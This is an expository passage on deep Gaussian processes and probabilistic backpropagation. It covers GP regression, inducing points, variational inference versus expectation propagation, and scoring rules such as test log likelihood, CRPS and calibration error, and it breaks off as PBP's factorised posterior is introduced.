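# Deep Gaussian processes and probabilistic backpropagation: how they are trained, and how their accuracy and uncertainty compare

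## Background: neural networks, Gaussian processes and approximate Bayesian inference

Bayesian neural networks and deep Gaussian processes are multi-layer regression models that predict a probability distribution instead of a single number. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights rather than one value for each. A Gaussian process (GP) is a distribution over functions, and a deep GP feeds the outputs of one layer of GPs into the next. Computing either model's exact predictions is infeasible on realistic data, so users train an approximation, and the choice of approximation can affect the error bars as much as the choice of model. *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Hernández-Lobato and Adams, 2015) introduced one such approximation, probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), for neural networks, and *Deep Gaussian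 Processes for Regression using Approximate Expectation Propagation* (Bui, Li and colleagues, 2016) extended it to deep GPs.

### A house price with an error bar

Suppose a valuer has the records of N sold houses. House n has a vector of features $x_n$ (floor area, age, distance to the station) and a price $y_n$. The valuer wants to predict the price $y_*$ of a new house with features $x_*$ and to attach an error bar. The usual model is

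$$y_n = f(x_n) + \varepsilon_n, \qquad \varepsilon_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where f is an unknown function and $\varepsilon_n$ is noise.

The error bar has two sources. Two houses with identical features still sell for different prices, because the records leave out the state of the kitchen and the patience of the seller. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ measures that spread, and more sales do not shrink it. The other source is ignorance of f. A valuer with two hundred flats and one farmhouse on file knows f well around the flats and hardly at all around the farmhouse, and here more sales would help. Since the noise is independent of f, the variances add:

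$$\mathrm{Var}(y_*) = \sigma^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f(x_*)).$$

If the standard deviation is 30,000 for the noise and 40,000 for the function value at $x_*$, it is 50,000 for the price. An ordinary network trained by least squares estimates f and, from its residuals, $\sigma^2$. It does not estimate the uncertainty in f, so its error bars are about as narrow for the farmhouse as for the flats.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

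The Bayesian way to get the second term is to treat the weights w of the model as unknown quantities with a probability distribution. The prior $p(w)$ is that distribution before any data; Hernández-Lobato and Adams use an independent Gaussian with mean zero for every weight. The likelihood is the density of the observed prices for given weights,

$$p(y \mid X, w) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}\big(y_n \mid f(x_n; w), \sigma^2\big).$$

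Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data have come in:

$$p(w \mid X, y) = \frac{p(y \mid X, w)\, p(w)}{p(y \mid X)}, \qquad p(y \mid X) = \int p(y \mid X, w)\, p(w)\, dw.$$

The denominator is the marginal likelihood, the density that the model as a whole, averaged over its prior, gave to the prices that occurred. It does not depend on w, but it does depend on hyperparameters such as $\sigma^2$ and the prior variance, and a common way to set these is to maximise it. Predictions come from the predictive distribution, which averages over every setting of the weights in proportion to its posterior probability:

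$$p(y_* \mid x_*, X, y) = \int p(y_* \mid x_*, w)\, p(w \mid X, y)\, dw.$$

For a linear model, $f(x) = x^\top w$, both integrals have exact answers. The log likelihood and the log of a Gaussian prior are both quadratic in $w$, so their sum is also quadratic and the posterior is Gaussian. In a neural network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = b + \sum_j v_j\, h(u_j^\top x)$, the weights $u_j$ are inside the nonlinear function $h$. The log posterior is therefore not quadratic in them, the posterior is not Gaussian or any other standard distribution, and the integrals have no known closed form. Computing the integrals on a grid is also infeasible, because a network with 13 input features and 50 hidden units has 751 weights and biases, and a grid with ten values for each would need $10^{751}$ evaluations.

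### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process gets round the weights by putting the prior on the function values themselves. The standard reference is Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, whose chapter *Regression* defines a GP as a set of random variables, usually infinite, in which every finite subset is jointly Gaussian. Here the random variables are the values of f at all possible inputs. A mean function, usually zero, and a covariance function or kernel $k(x, x')$ specify the process completely. The kernel gives the covariance between the function values at two inputs, and a common choice is the squared exponential,

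$$k(x, x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{|x - x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The length-scale $\ell$ is roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably, and $\sigma_f^2$ sets how far it strays from its mean.

Under this prior the N observed prices and the unknown value $f(x_*)$ are jointly Gaussian, so prediction needs only the textbook formula for conditioning one part of a Gaussian on another. Write K for the N × N matrix of kernel values between training inputs and $k_*$ for the vector of kernel values between $x_*$ and the training inputs. Then $f(x_*)$ has a Gaussian posterior with

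$$\text{mean} = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \text{variance} = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

The variance at a location is the prior variance minus the reduction due to the data. An error bar for the price, rather than for f alone, also includes the variance $\sigma^2$.

A minimal example has one feature, floor area, and one sale, a house of 100 square metres that sold for one unit above the average price. The length-scale is 20 square metres, the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1. At 100 square metres, the formulas give a mean of 0.91 and a function variance of 0.09. At 120, they give 0.55 and 0.67. At 160, three length-scales from the sale, the mean is 0.01 and the variance is back to 1.00 to two decimals, so the sale has almost no effect on the prediction for houses of that size.

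The observed prices y do not appear in the variance formula. With the kernel and noise level fixed, a GP's error bars depend only on where the inputs lie, and a surprising price does not widen them. Surprises act through the hyperparameters, which the log marginal likelihood (exact, for a GP) is used to set:

$$\log p(y \mid X) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, y^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y - \tfrac{1}{2} \log |K + \sigma^2 I| - \tfrac{N}{2} \log 2\pi.$$

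*Regression* shows how strongly a GP's fit depends on its hyperparameters, using data from a GP with length-scale 1 and noise standard deviation 0.1. When the length-scale was fixed at 0.3, the best-fitting noise fell to 0.00005, and the model explained nearly every wiggle as signal. When it was fixed at 3, the noise rose to 0.89, and the model treated the same wiggles as noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher at the true settings. The split between noise and ignorance of f therefore depends on how the kernel allows f to vary, as well as on the data.

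### The cubic cost, and inducing points

The obstacle to using exact GPs on large datasets is inverting the N × N matrix. This is usually done with a Cholesky factorisation, which takes about $N^3/6$ operations and is repeated at every step of fitting the hyperparameters. The robot-arm dataset used as the example application in *Regression* has 44,484 training points, so a full factorisation would take around $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ operations on a matrix with almost two billion entries. *Safe Learning Predictive Control for Ego-World Robotic Systems* (2026) still gives order $N^3$ for training an exact GP and order $N^2$ for a prediction. Methods based on conjugate gradients avoid the direct factorisation, but the models in this literature mostly use a different approach.

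That device is a small set of M inducing points, input locations $Z = (z_1, \dots, z_M)$ with function values $u = f(Z)$, which stand in for the full training set. Snelson and Ghahramani proposed them in 2006. The intuition, as *Variational Inference in Sparse Gaussian Process Regression and Latent Variable Models* (2014) puts it, is that many training points are redundant. A thousand sales of similar flats pin down one small stretch of the function, and a few well-placed values could describe that stretch nearly as well. Predictions then use the training data only through u. In the algebra, a low-rank matrix takes the place of K:

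$$K \approx K_{NM} K_{MM}^{-1} K_{MN},$$

where $K_{NM}$ holds the kernel values between training inputs and inducing locations. The only matrix left to invert is M × M, at order $M^3$. Forming the products with $K_{NM}$ costs order $NM^2$, which dominates when M is much smaller than N, and storage falls from order $N^2$ to order $NM$. For the robot-arm data with 500 inducing points, $NM^2$ is about $1.1 \times 10^{10}$, a saving of roughly a thousandfold.

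Bui and colleagues sort these approximations into two classes. Some replace the GP with a simpler model in which the function values are independent of each other given u, including the fully independent training conditional (FITC), which they use. Others keep the original GP and approximate only its posterior. FITC recovers the exact GP when M = N and the inducing points are placed on the training inputs. How far M can fall below N depends on the function's length-scale, since shorter length-scales need more inducing points. *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression* (2020) examines how large M must be. It also notes that GP regression is unusual because its posterior can be written down but takes too much computation to evaluate, whereas in most Bayesian models people approximate because they cannot write the posterior down.

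### Infinitely wide networks

Neural networks and GPs look like different kinds of object, but Radford Neal showed in 1994 that one turns into the other. Take the one-hidden-layer network above, with H hidden units, and draw all its weights at random from the prior, independently, with the output weights $v_j$ having mean zero and variance $\omega^2/H$. The output at a given x is a bias plus a sum of H independent, identically distributed terms. By the central limit theorem the sum becomes Gaussian as H grows. The multivariate version of the theorem makes the outputs at any finite set of inputs jointly Gaussian, and that is the definition of a GP. With a Gaussian bias of variance $\sigma_b^2$, its kernel is

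$$k(x, x') = \sigma_b^2 + \omega^2\, \mathbb{E}_u\big[h(u^\top x)\, h(u^\top x')\big].$$

The scaling by 1/H matters, since without it the variance of the output would grow without limit.

Neal showed that the limit exists but did not evaluate the expectation. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, evaluated it for sigmoidal and Gaussian hidden units, which, surprisingly, makes exact prediction easier for an infinite network than for a finite one. On data with a single input, he found that finite networks generally needed hundreds of hidden units to match the GP's performance, although ten were sometimes enough. He also noted that convergence to a GP requires fixed hyperparameters. If the variance of the output weights has a prior, as it often does in Bayesian treatments of neural networks, the hidden units are no longer independent and the central limit theorem does not apply.

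All of this concerns the prior. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that the exact posterior of a wide Bayesian network also converges to the GP's posterior, which until then had only limited empirical support.

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the argument to deep networks by widening one layer after another and computing each layer's kernel from the kernel of the layer below. The result is an ordinary GP with a more elaborate kernel, not a deep GP. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) accordingly lists deep GPs as less related to such limits than one might expect. The lecture notes *Deep GPs* show that a deep GP also becomes an ordinary GP if the number of dimensions passed between its layers goes to infinity. A deep GP differs from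 an ordinary one because only a limited number of values pass from one layer to the next.

### Two ways to fit an approximate posterior

Finite Bayesian networks and deep GPs both leave the user with a posterior p that has no usable formula. The standard response is to choose a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and look for the member q closest to p. "Closest" needs a measure, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

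$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p) = \int q(w) \log \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\, dw,$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)$ averages the log ratio over places where q has mass, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$ over places where p has mass, and the two can lead to very different answers.

Variational inference (VI) minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)$. It cannot do so directly, since p is unknown, but for any q the log marginal likelihood splits into two parts:

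$$\log p(y \mid X) = \int q(w) \log \frac{p(y \mid X, w)\, p(w)}{q(w)}\, dw + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w) \,\Vert\, p(w \mid X, y)\big).$$

The left side does not depend on q, so raising the first term on the right lowers the second, the KL term, by the same amount. The first term contains only the likelihood, the prior and q, all of which are available. It is also a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, because the KL term is never negative. VI therefore turns an integration problem into an optimisation problem. *A Tutorial on Sparse Gaussian Processes and Variational Inference* (2020) explains that, in a sparse GP, VI optimises the inducing locations and the mean and covariance of a Gaussian over u.

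Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$ over Gaussian q has a simpler solution in theory. The minimiser is the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as p, so the method is called moment matching. But the mean and covariance of p are intractable integrals.

A posterior with two peaks shows the contrast. Minka (2005) works through such a case in *Divergence measures and message passing*. In the simpler example used here, a single weight has a posterior with 60% of its mass in a Gaussian peak at −2 and 40% in a peak at +2, each with standard deviation 0.5. The table compares two Gaussian approximations, one centered on the larger peak and one with the mean and variance of the whole posterior.

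| Approximation q | KL(q‖p), in nats | KL(p‖q), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Mean −2, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.1 |
| Mean −0.4, standard deviation 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The narrow Gaussian has a much lower $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)$ than the broad one. Its mass lies entirely where p has mass, and ignoring the other peak adds only $-\log 0.6$, about half a nat. The broad Gaussian's divergence is higher because it places mass in the valley between the peaks. Under $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$ the order reverses, because 40% of p falls where the narrow Gaussian has almost no density, which makes $\log(p/q)$ very large there.

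Neither answer is good, because the narrow one leaves out 40% of the posterior probability and the broad one has its highest density at −0.4, where the density of the true posterior is about seventy times lower. Minka concludes that no divergence is inherently better and that the choice depends on which properties of p one wants to preserve. There is less reason to cover every peak for a neural network, because exchanging two hidden units together with their weights leaves the function unchanged, so many peaks are copies of each other. Dropping a copy loses nothing, but a Gaussian stretched over two copies is centred on weights that may fit the data badly.

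Moment matching and minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)$ can also give different variances when the posterior has a single peak. Suppose two weights each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and q must treat them as independent, which is the mean-field approximation. Moment matching returns the correct variance of 1 for each weight, while minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)$ returns 0.19, the variance of one weight when the other is known. This underestimate is the usual reason given for expecting mean-field VI to be overconfident, though its effect on predictions depends on how the weights combine in the function.

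### Matching moments one data point at a time

Assumed density filtering (ADF) and expectation propagation (EP) make moment matching feasible by handling one likelihood factor at a time. ADF starts from the prior and processes the data points in sequence. For each point, it multiplies the current Gaussian q by the point's exact likelihood and computes the mean and variance of the product. For many models, these moments can be computed exactly or nearly so. ADF then replaces the product with a Gaussian that has the same moments.

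*Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Minka, 2013; originally from 2001) illustrates this with a signal hidden in clutter. Each observation comes either from a Gaussian centred on the signal's unknown location or from a broad background, and which one is unknown. The exact posterior after $n$ observations is a mixture of $2^n$ Gaussians, which is more than a million for 20 observations. Assumed-density filtering (ADF) approximates this mixture with a single Gaussian. For each observation, it computes the probability that the point is not clutter and moves its estimate of the location in proportion to that probability. Because the probability depends on the current estimate, the result depends on the order of the data, and ADF may discard information early that turns out to matter later.

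EP repairs this by going back. It writes the approximate posterior as the prior times one Gaussian factor $\tilde{t}_n$ for each data point and refines the factors in turn:

1. Divide q by $\tilde{t}_n$. The result is the cavity distribution, which *Stochastic Expectation Propagation* (2015) describes as an approximation to the posterior one would get by leaving point n out.
2. Multiply the cavity by the exact likelihood of point n and compute the mean and variance of the product.
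3. Let the new q be the Gaussian with those moments.
4. Divide the new q by the cavity to get the new $\tilde{t}_n$.

The division in step 1 keeps the algorithm from counting a data point twice. If all factors start at 1, the first pass is identical to ADF, and EP typically needs four or five passes in total. On the clutter problem, EP was more accurate than ADF, and more accurate than variational Bayes, Laplace's method and sampling for a similar amount of computation. Unlike ADF, EP must store one factor per data point and is not guaranteed to converge.

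Matching moments locally also does not necessarily minimise $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$ for the whole posterior, and the resulting approximation does not always cover every peak. In one run of the clutter problem, with 20 observations and a posterior with three peaks, ordinary EP failed to converge. A restricted version converged, but to a single peak, as did variational Bayes and Laplace's method. In such cases, Minka advises reconsidering the approximating family before changing the algorithm. PBP is based on ADF, with some of EP's refinements, and needs further approximations to propagate means and variances through the layers of a network.

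### Methods that serve as yardsticks

The experiments repeatedly use four other methods for comparison. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples of the weights by simulating a particle that moves over the surface of the log posterior. If run for long enough, it samples from the true posterior, but this takes too much computation for most large problems. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds random noise to each step, so that the successive weights approximate posterior samples. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network with randomly chosen units or weights switched off, keeps switching them off at prediction time, and averages the results. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starts and averages their predictions.

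## How to score a prediction and its uncertainty

Experiments on Bayesian neural networks and deep GPs usually report two numbers for each method and dataset, the root mean squared error (RMSE) and the test log likelihood. Both come from $N_*$ test cases that the model did not see in training. Write $y_i$ for the true value of case i, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ for the mean and standard deviation of the model's predictive distribution $p_i$. The two scores are

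$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N_*}\sum_{i=1}^{N_*} (y_i - \mu_i)^2}, \qquad \text{test log likelihood} = \frac{1}{N_*}\sum_{i=1}^{N_*} \log p_i(y_i).$$

RMSE rewards accurate means and nothing else. Since $\sigma_i$ does not appear in it, two models with the same means tie, whatever their error bars. The log likelihood rewards a high density at the value that occurred. For a Gaussian prediction,

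$$\log p_i(y_i) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi - \ln \sigma_i - \frac{(y_i - \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}.$$

The second term penalises wide error bars, and the third penalises errors that are large relative to the stated bar.

Suppose a model has an RMSE of 3 and states the same σ for every case. Its average squared error is 9, so its average log likelihood is $-0.919 - \ln\sigma - 9/(2\sigma^2)$. This gives about −2.52 nats for a σ of 3, −5.42 for 1, and −3.17 for 9. Error bars three times too narrow thus lower the score by 2.90 nats, while bars three times too wide lower it by only 0.65. Single cases can also dominate the average. A test value ten standard deviations from its predicted mean loses 50 nats, enough to lower the average over 100 cases by half a nat. Van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes*, give this emphasis on the tails as a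 reason not to rely on the log likelihood alone.

### Why the log likelihood is a proper scoring rule

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster who believes in a distribution q gets the best expected score by stating q. The rule is strictly proper if every other statement does worse. The log likelihood passes the stricter test. If outcomes come from q and the model states p, its expected shortfall is

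$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(y)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y)] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p),$$

which is zero only if p equals q. Squared error is proper but not strictly proper, because every distribution with the right mean attains the best expected value.

The logarithm matters because averaging the density itself encourages overconfidence, as Gneiting and Raftery show. If outcomes come from a standard Gaussian, the true density averages 0.28 at the outcomes. A uniform density on the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 averages 0.40, although it assigns zero probability to 92% of outcomes and its expected log likelihood is therefore minus infinity.

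A strictly proper rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, but no real model predicts the true distribution exactly. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. When the target takes only a few distinct values, such as whole-number grades, a model can also raise its log likelihood without limit by putting ever narrower spikes of density on those values. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a 2005 prediction contest.

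### The best constant error bar

A raw log likelihood of, say, −2.5 means little without a reference point, but the RMSE supplies one. For a Gaussian prediction with the same σ everywhere, the average score is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi - \ln\sigma - \text{RMSE}^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Setting its derivative with respect to σ to zero gives

$$-\frac{1}{\sigma} + \frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{\sigma^3} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \quad \sigma = \text{RMSE}.$$

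Substituting this back gives the best score that a constant error bar could have reached in hindsight:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2} - \ln(\text{RMSE}) = -1.419 - \ln(\text{RMSE}).$$

With an RMSE of 3, the benchmark is −2.52, the best of the three scores in the example above. It uses only the two numbers most papers print, so anyone can apply it to published tables, including those for PBP and the 2016 deep GP comparison.

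A score near the benchmark shows no net gain from letting the error bars vary with the input. A score far below it shows that the error bars are badly scaled, since a constant error bar would have scored higher. A score above it usually means that the model gave wider error bars to the cases that were harder to predict. Suppose half the test cases have errors with standard deviation 1 and the other half 4.12, which again makes the RMSE 3. A model that assigns the correct standard deviation to each case scores −2.13, a gain of 0.39 nats over the constant error bar. A model that swaps the two values scores −5.89.

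The benchmark applies only to Gaussian predictions, and a prediction of another shape can beat it with a constant width. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, give an example where the noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Their Gaussian model had an RMSE of 1.000 and scored −1.420, almost exactly the benchmark. Their Laplace model had a slightly wrong mean and a worse RMSE of 1.025, which lowers its benchmark to −1.444, but it scored −1.389 because its noise had the right shape.

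The formula is also only approximate when scores are averaged over several random splits into training and test data, as they usually are in papers. If the RMSE varies between splits, the logarithm of its average is higher than the average of its logarithms, so the formula's result is slightly too low. With RMSEs of 2 and 4 on two splits, the formula gives −2.52 from the average RMSE, but the average of the two separate benchmarks is −2.46. If the RMSE varies by about 10% between splits, the discrepancy is only about 0.005 nats.

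### Why the units matter

Multiplying the target by s spreads the same probability over a range s times as wide, which divides the density by s. Every log likelihood then changes by the same amount:

$$\log p_{\text{new}}(s\,y) = \log p_{\text{old}}(y) - \ln s.$$

If the valuer gives house prices in single units of currency instead of thousands, s is 1,000 and the score drops by 6.91 nats, although the predictions are the same. Standardising the target to unit variance likewise changes the score by the log of the target's standard deviation. Scores in different units are therefore not comparable, and a positive log likelihood doesn't show that the predictions are good, because densities exceed 1 whenever the unit is large enough.

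Changing the unit does not affect the gap between two models' scores on the same data. It also does not affect the gap between a model's score and its constant-bar benchmark, because ln(RMSE) shifts by ln(s) as well. A common unit does not make scores from different datasets directly comparable. Gneiting and Raftery consider scores directly comparable only on exactly the same set of cases, because some cases are harder to predict than others.

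### Coverage and calibration error

Interval coverage is the fraction of true values that fall inside their prediction intervals. It should be close to 95% for 95% intervals, which are $\mu_i \pm 1.96\,\sigma_i$ for Gaussian predictions. Lower coverage means overconfidence. Coverage is easy to interpret, but it ignores the width of the intervals.

Calibration error repeats the check at several levels. In Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, the user picks levels $p_1, \dots, p_m$ and counts the fraction $\hat p_j$ of true values that lie at or below the model's predicted $p_j$ quantile. The error is

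$$\text{cal} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,(p_j - \hat p_j)^2,$$

with all weights $w_j$ equal to 1 in their experiments. Van der Lende and colleagues instead average the absolute gap between the stated and the observed coverage of central intervals, so "calibration error" is not the same quantity in every paper.

A low calibration error does not make a forecast useful. Kuleshov and colleagues note that a forecaster who ignores the inputs and always predicts the overall distribution of y is perfectly calibrated, so they also measure sharpness, the average variance of the predictions. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) shows that even random error bars can pass a calibration test. In its example, the target y is standard Gaussian, and the model predicts a Cauchy distribution centred on zero with width |z|, where z is drawn afresh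 from a standard Gaussian, independently of y. The ratio y/|z| has exactly a standard Cauchy distribution, so y falls below each predicted quantile exactly as often as it should, even though the widths contain no information about the errors.

Levi and colleagues propose the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) as a remedy. It sorts the test cases by stated standard deviation, divides them into bins, and compares the root mean predicted variance (RMV) of each bin with the bin's RMSE:

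$$\text{ENCE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|\text{RMV}_b - \text{RMSE}_b|}{\text{RMV}_b}.$$

Random error bars fail this test because the bins with small stated standard deviations do not have small errors. Using the same well-chosen error bar for every prediction still gives an ENCE of zero, so Levi and colleagues also measure how much the stated deviations vary. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) cautions that binning only roughly captures calibration at individual inputs and that outliers can distort the ENCE.

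### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the squared distance between the predicted cumulative distribution F and a step at the true value:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2 dz = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|,$$

where X and X′ are independent draws from F. Lower is better. The second form shows that the CRPS rewards probability placed near the true value, whereas the log likelihood depends only on the density exactly at that value. The CRPS has the same unit as the target and reduces to the absolute error if the prediction is a single number. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. For a Gaussian prediction, with $t = (y-\mu)/\sigma$ and with φ and Φ the standard Gaussian density and cumulative distribution, it equals

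$$\sigma\Big[t\,\big(2\Phi(t) - 1\big) + 2\varphi(t) - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big].$$

The CRPS is now a common choice. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), which covers models for optical pulse signals, describes it alongside coverage and the ENCE. One drawback is that noisy cases dominate the average. A perfect Gaussian forecast with standard deviation $\sigma$ has an expected CRPS of $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, so a case with ten times the standard deviation contributes ten times as much.

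The table shows all these measures for the earlier example, with the extra assumption that the errors are Gaussian. The calibration error uses the nine levels from 10% to 90%.

| Stated σ | RMSE | Log likelihood | 95% coverage | Calibration error | ENCE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 3 | −2.52 | 95% | 0 | 0 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 3 | −5.42 | 49% | 0.22 | 2.00 | 1.96 |
| 9 | 3 | −3.17 | 100% | 0.27 | 0.67 | 2.49 |

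Every measure except RMSE ranks the correct error bar first, but the measures rank the wrong ones differently. The wide bars score better on log likelihood and ENCE, while the narrow bars score better on CRPS and calibration error. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) uses the same kind of pair, one Gaussian too wide and the other too narrow by the same factor, to show that strictly proper rules can rank the same two forecasts differently. Of the two proper scores in the table, log likelihood is the better guide for a user who mainly fears unexpectedly large errors.

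Proper scores change very little when predictions are mildly miscalibrated. Stating standard deviations 10% too small lowers the log likelihood by 0.012 nats and raises the CRPS by 0.3%. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) simulated perfectly calibrated predictions, shrank every standard deviation by 10%, and checked which metrics changed by at least 3%. Metrics based on coverage levels or bins almost always did, while proper scores generally did not. They also applied four recalibration methods to networks trained on 16 real datasets. In nearly every case at least one metric improved and another got worse, so it would be easy to choose a metric that makes a method look good.

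### One Gaussian or a mixture

A model's log likelihood depends on the full shape of its predictive distribution, not only on its mean and variance. *Deep Sigma Point Processes* (Jankowiak, Pleiss and Gardner, 2020) explains that a sparse GP with one layer predicts with a single Gaussian, but a deep GP predicts with a continuous mixture of Gaussians. In practice, the user approximates this mixture by drawing S samples of the hidden layers and averaging the resulting densities. Some implementations then replace the mixture with one Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, as van der Lende and colleagues do for their deep ensembles.

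Take an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred on −3 and +3, each with standard deviation 1. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 10. The matching single Gaussian is much flatter, and the two score outcomes very differently:

| Outcome | Log density, mixture | Log density, single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| y = 3 | −1.61 | −2.52 |
| y = 0 | −5.42 | −2.07 |
| Average, if the mixture is true | −2.11 | −2.57 |

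RMSE is the same for the mixture and the single Gaussian. If the data fall into two groups, reducing the mixture to one Gaussian lowers the log score by 0.46 nats. If the two peaks are an artefact of the approximation and outcomes fall between them, the reduction improves the score. A comparison between a method scored on its full mixture and another scored on a single Gaussian therefore partly measures this difference in scoring. The correct log score for the mixture is the log of the average component density. Averaging the logs of the component densities gives a lower number, −9.92 instead of −1.61 at y = 3. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) notes that the CRPS has a closed form for a finite mixture of Gaussians, so calculating it adds no sampling error.

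### Why a high score need not mean a good posterior

A higher test log likelihood does not always mean that a method came closer to the true posterior, although papers on approximate inference often treat it as evidence of this. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) give an example with PBP in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*. They trained networks with 50 hidden units on 80 points from a cubic curve, with no training data between −1 and 1, and used long HMC runs as the reference posterior. PBP's mean predictions matched those of HMC, but its uncertainty was far too small. On test points spread evenly from −4 to 4, PBP still had the higher log likelihood, at −0.25 compared with −0.42 for HMC.

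This happened because the prior allowed much wigglier functions than the cubic. The true posterior widened in the gap, as it should under that prior, but the actual curve passed smoothly through, so PBP's unjustified confidence happened to improve its score. Coverage and RMSE can mislead in the same way because they also compare predictions with data, not with the posterior. On a second task, where the prior suited the function better, the scores were more informative, with HMC at −1.40 and PBP at −106.78.

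Deshpande and colleagues found the same effect in linear regression, where the exact posterior has a formula, so the effect does not depend on a neural network or an imperfect HMC run. They fitted a model with constant noise to 100 points whose noise grew with x. Starting from a nearly exact approximation, they increased its variance step by step. The test log likelihood rose as the approximation got worse, because the extra spread in the weights made up for the noise the model left out. The exact 95% interval for the slope was 0.63 to 1.07, but the approximation with the highest test log likelihood gave −0.29 to 1.99. Because that interval includes zero, an analyst who chose by test log likelihood could not have concluded that x had any effect.

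With ten data points and a linear model whose form and noise level were correct, some inflated approximations still scored significantly higher than the exact posterior. The log likelihood estimates how close the predictions are to the process that generated the data. With little data, the exact posterior's predictions may not match that process closely, and an approximation's predictions can be closer by chance. Deshpande and colleagues expect the discrepancy to fade with more data if the model is correct, but they add that practically no model of real data is correct.

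None of this is a reason to avoid the log likelihood if the goal is only good predictions. Jankowiak and colleagues train a relative of the deep GP directly on its predictive density, without trying to approximate a posterior, and often gain as much as a nat per data point over other methods, including variational deep GPs. A claim about the posterior itself requires different evidence, such as a comparison with long HMC runs or with a model whose posterior is known exactly.

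## Training a Bayesian neural network with probabilistic backpropagation

Assumed density filtering processes each data point by multiplying the current posterior by that point's likelihood and finding the mean and variance of the result. These moments have no closed form in a neural network, so probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), which Hernández-Lobato and Adams introduced in 2015, approximates them in two sweeps. The forward sweep propagates means and variances through the network and computes an approximate log probability of the target. The backward sweep computes the gradients of that log probability with respect to the mean and variance of each weight, and two short formulas use these gradients to calculate the new means and variances. PBP has no learning rate or weight decay to tune.

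### The model and its priors

The network has one linear output and hidden units with the rectified linear (ReLU) activation, max(0, a). Each layer takes the outputs z of the layer below, appends a constant 1 for the bias, and computes

$$a = \frac{W z}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where n is the number of inputs including the bias. Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ keeps the scale of a independent of the width of the layer below. The target is the network's output plus Gaussian noise, and every weight has a Gaussian prior:

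$$p(y_n \mid x_n, W, \gamma) = \mathcal{N}\big(y_n \mid f(x_n; W), \gamma^{-1}\big), \qquad p(w \mid \lambda) = \mathcal{N}(w \mid 0, \lambda^{-1}).$$

Here γ and λ are precisions, the inverses of variances. PBP learns both from the data, so each needs a prior. Hernández-Lobato and Adams use a gamma distribution with shape 6 and rate 6, which has mean 1 and carries as much information as 12 earlier observations with an empirical variance of 1. A few hundred data points easily outweigh this prior. A prior centred on 1 suits only standardised data, so they rescale the features and the target to mean zero and unit variance, then convert predictions back to the target's original scale.

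### The factorised approximation and the prior factors

PBP approximates the posterior by a product of independent distributions:

$$q(W, \gamma, \lambda) = \Big[\prod_w \mathcal{N}(w \mid m_w, v_w)\Big]\; \mathrm{Gam}(\gamma \mid \alpha^\gamma, \beta^\gamma)\; \mathrm{Gam}(\lambda \mid \alpha^\lambda, \beta^\lambda).$$

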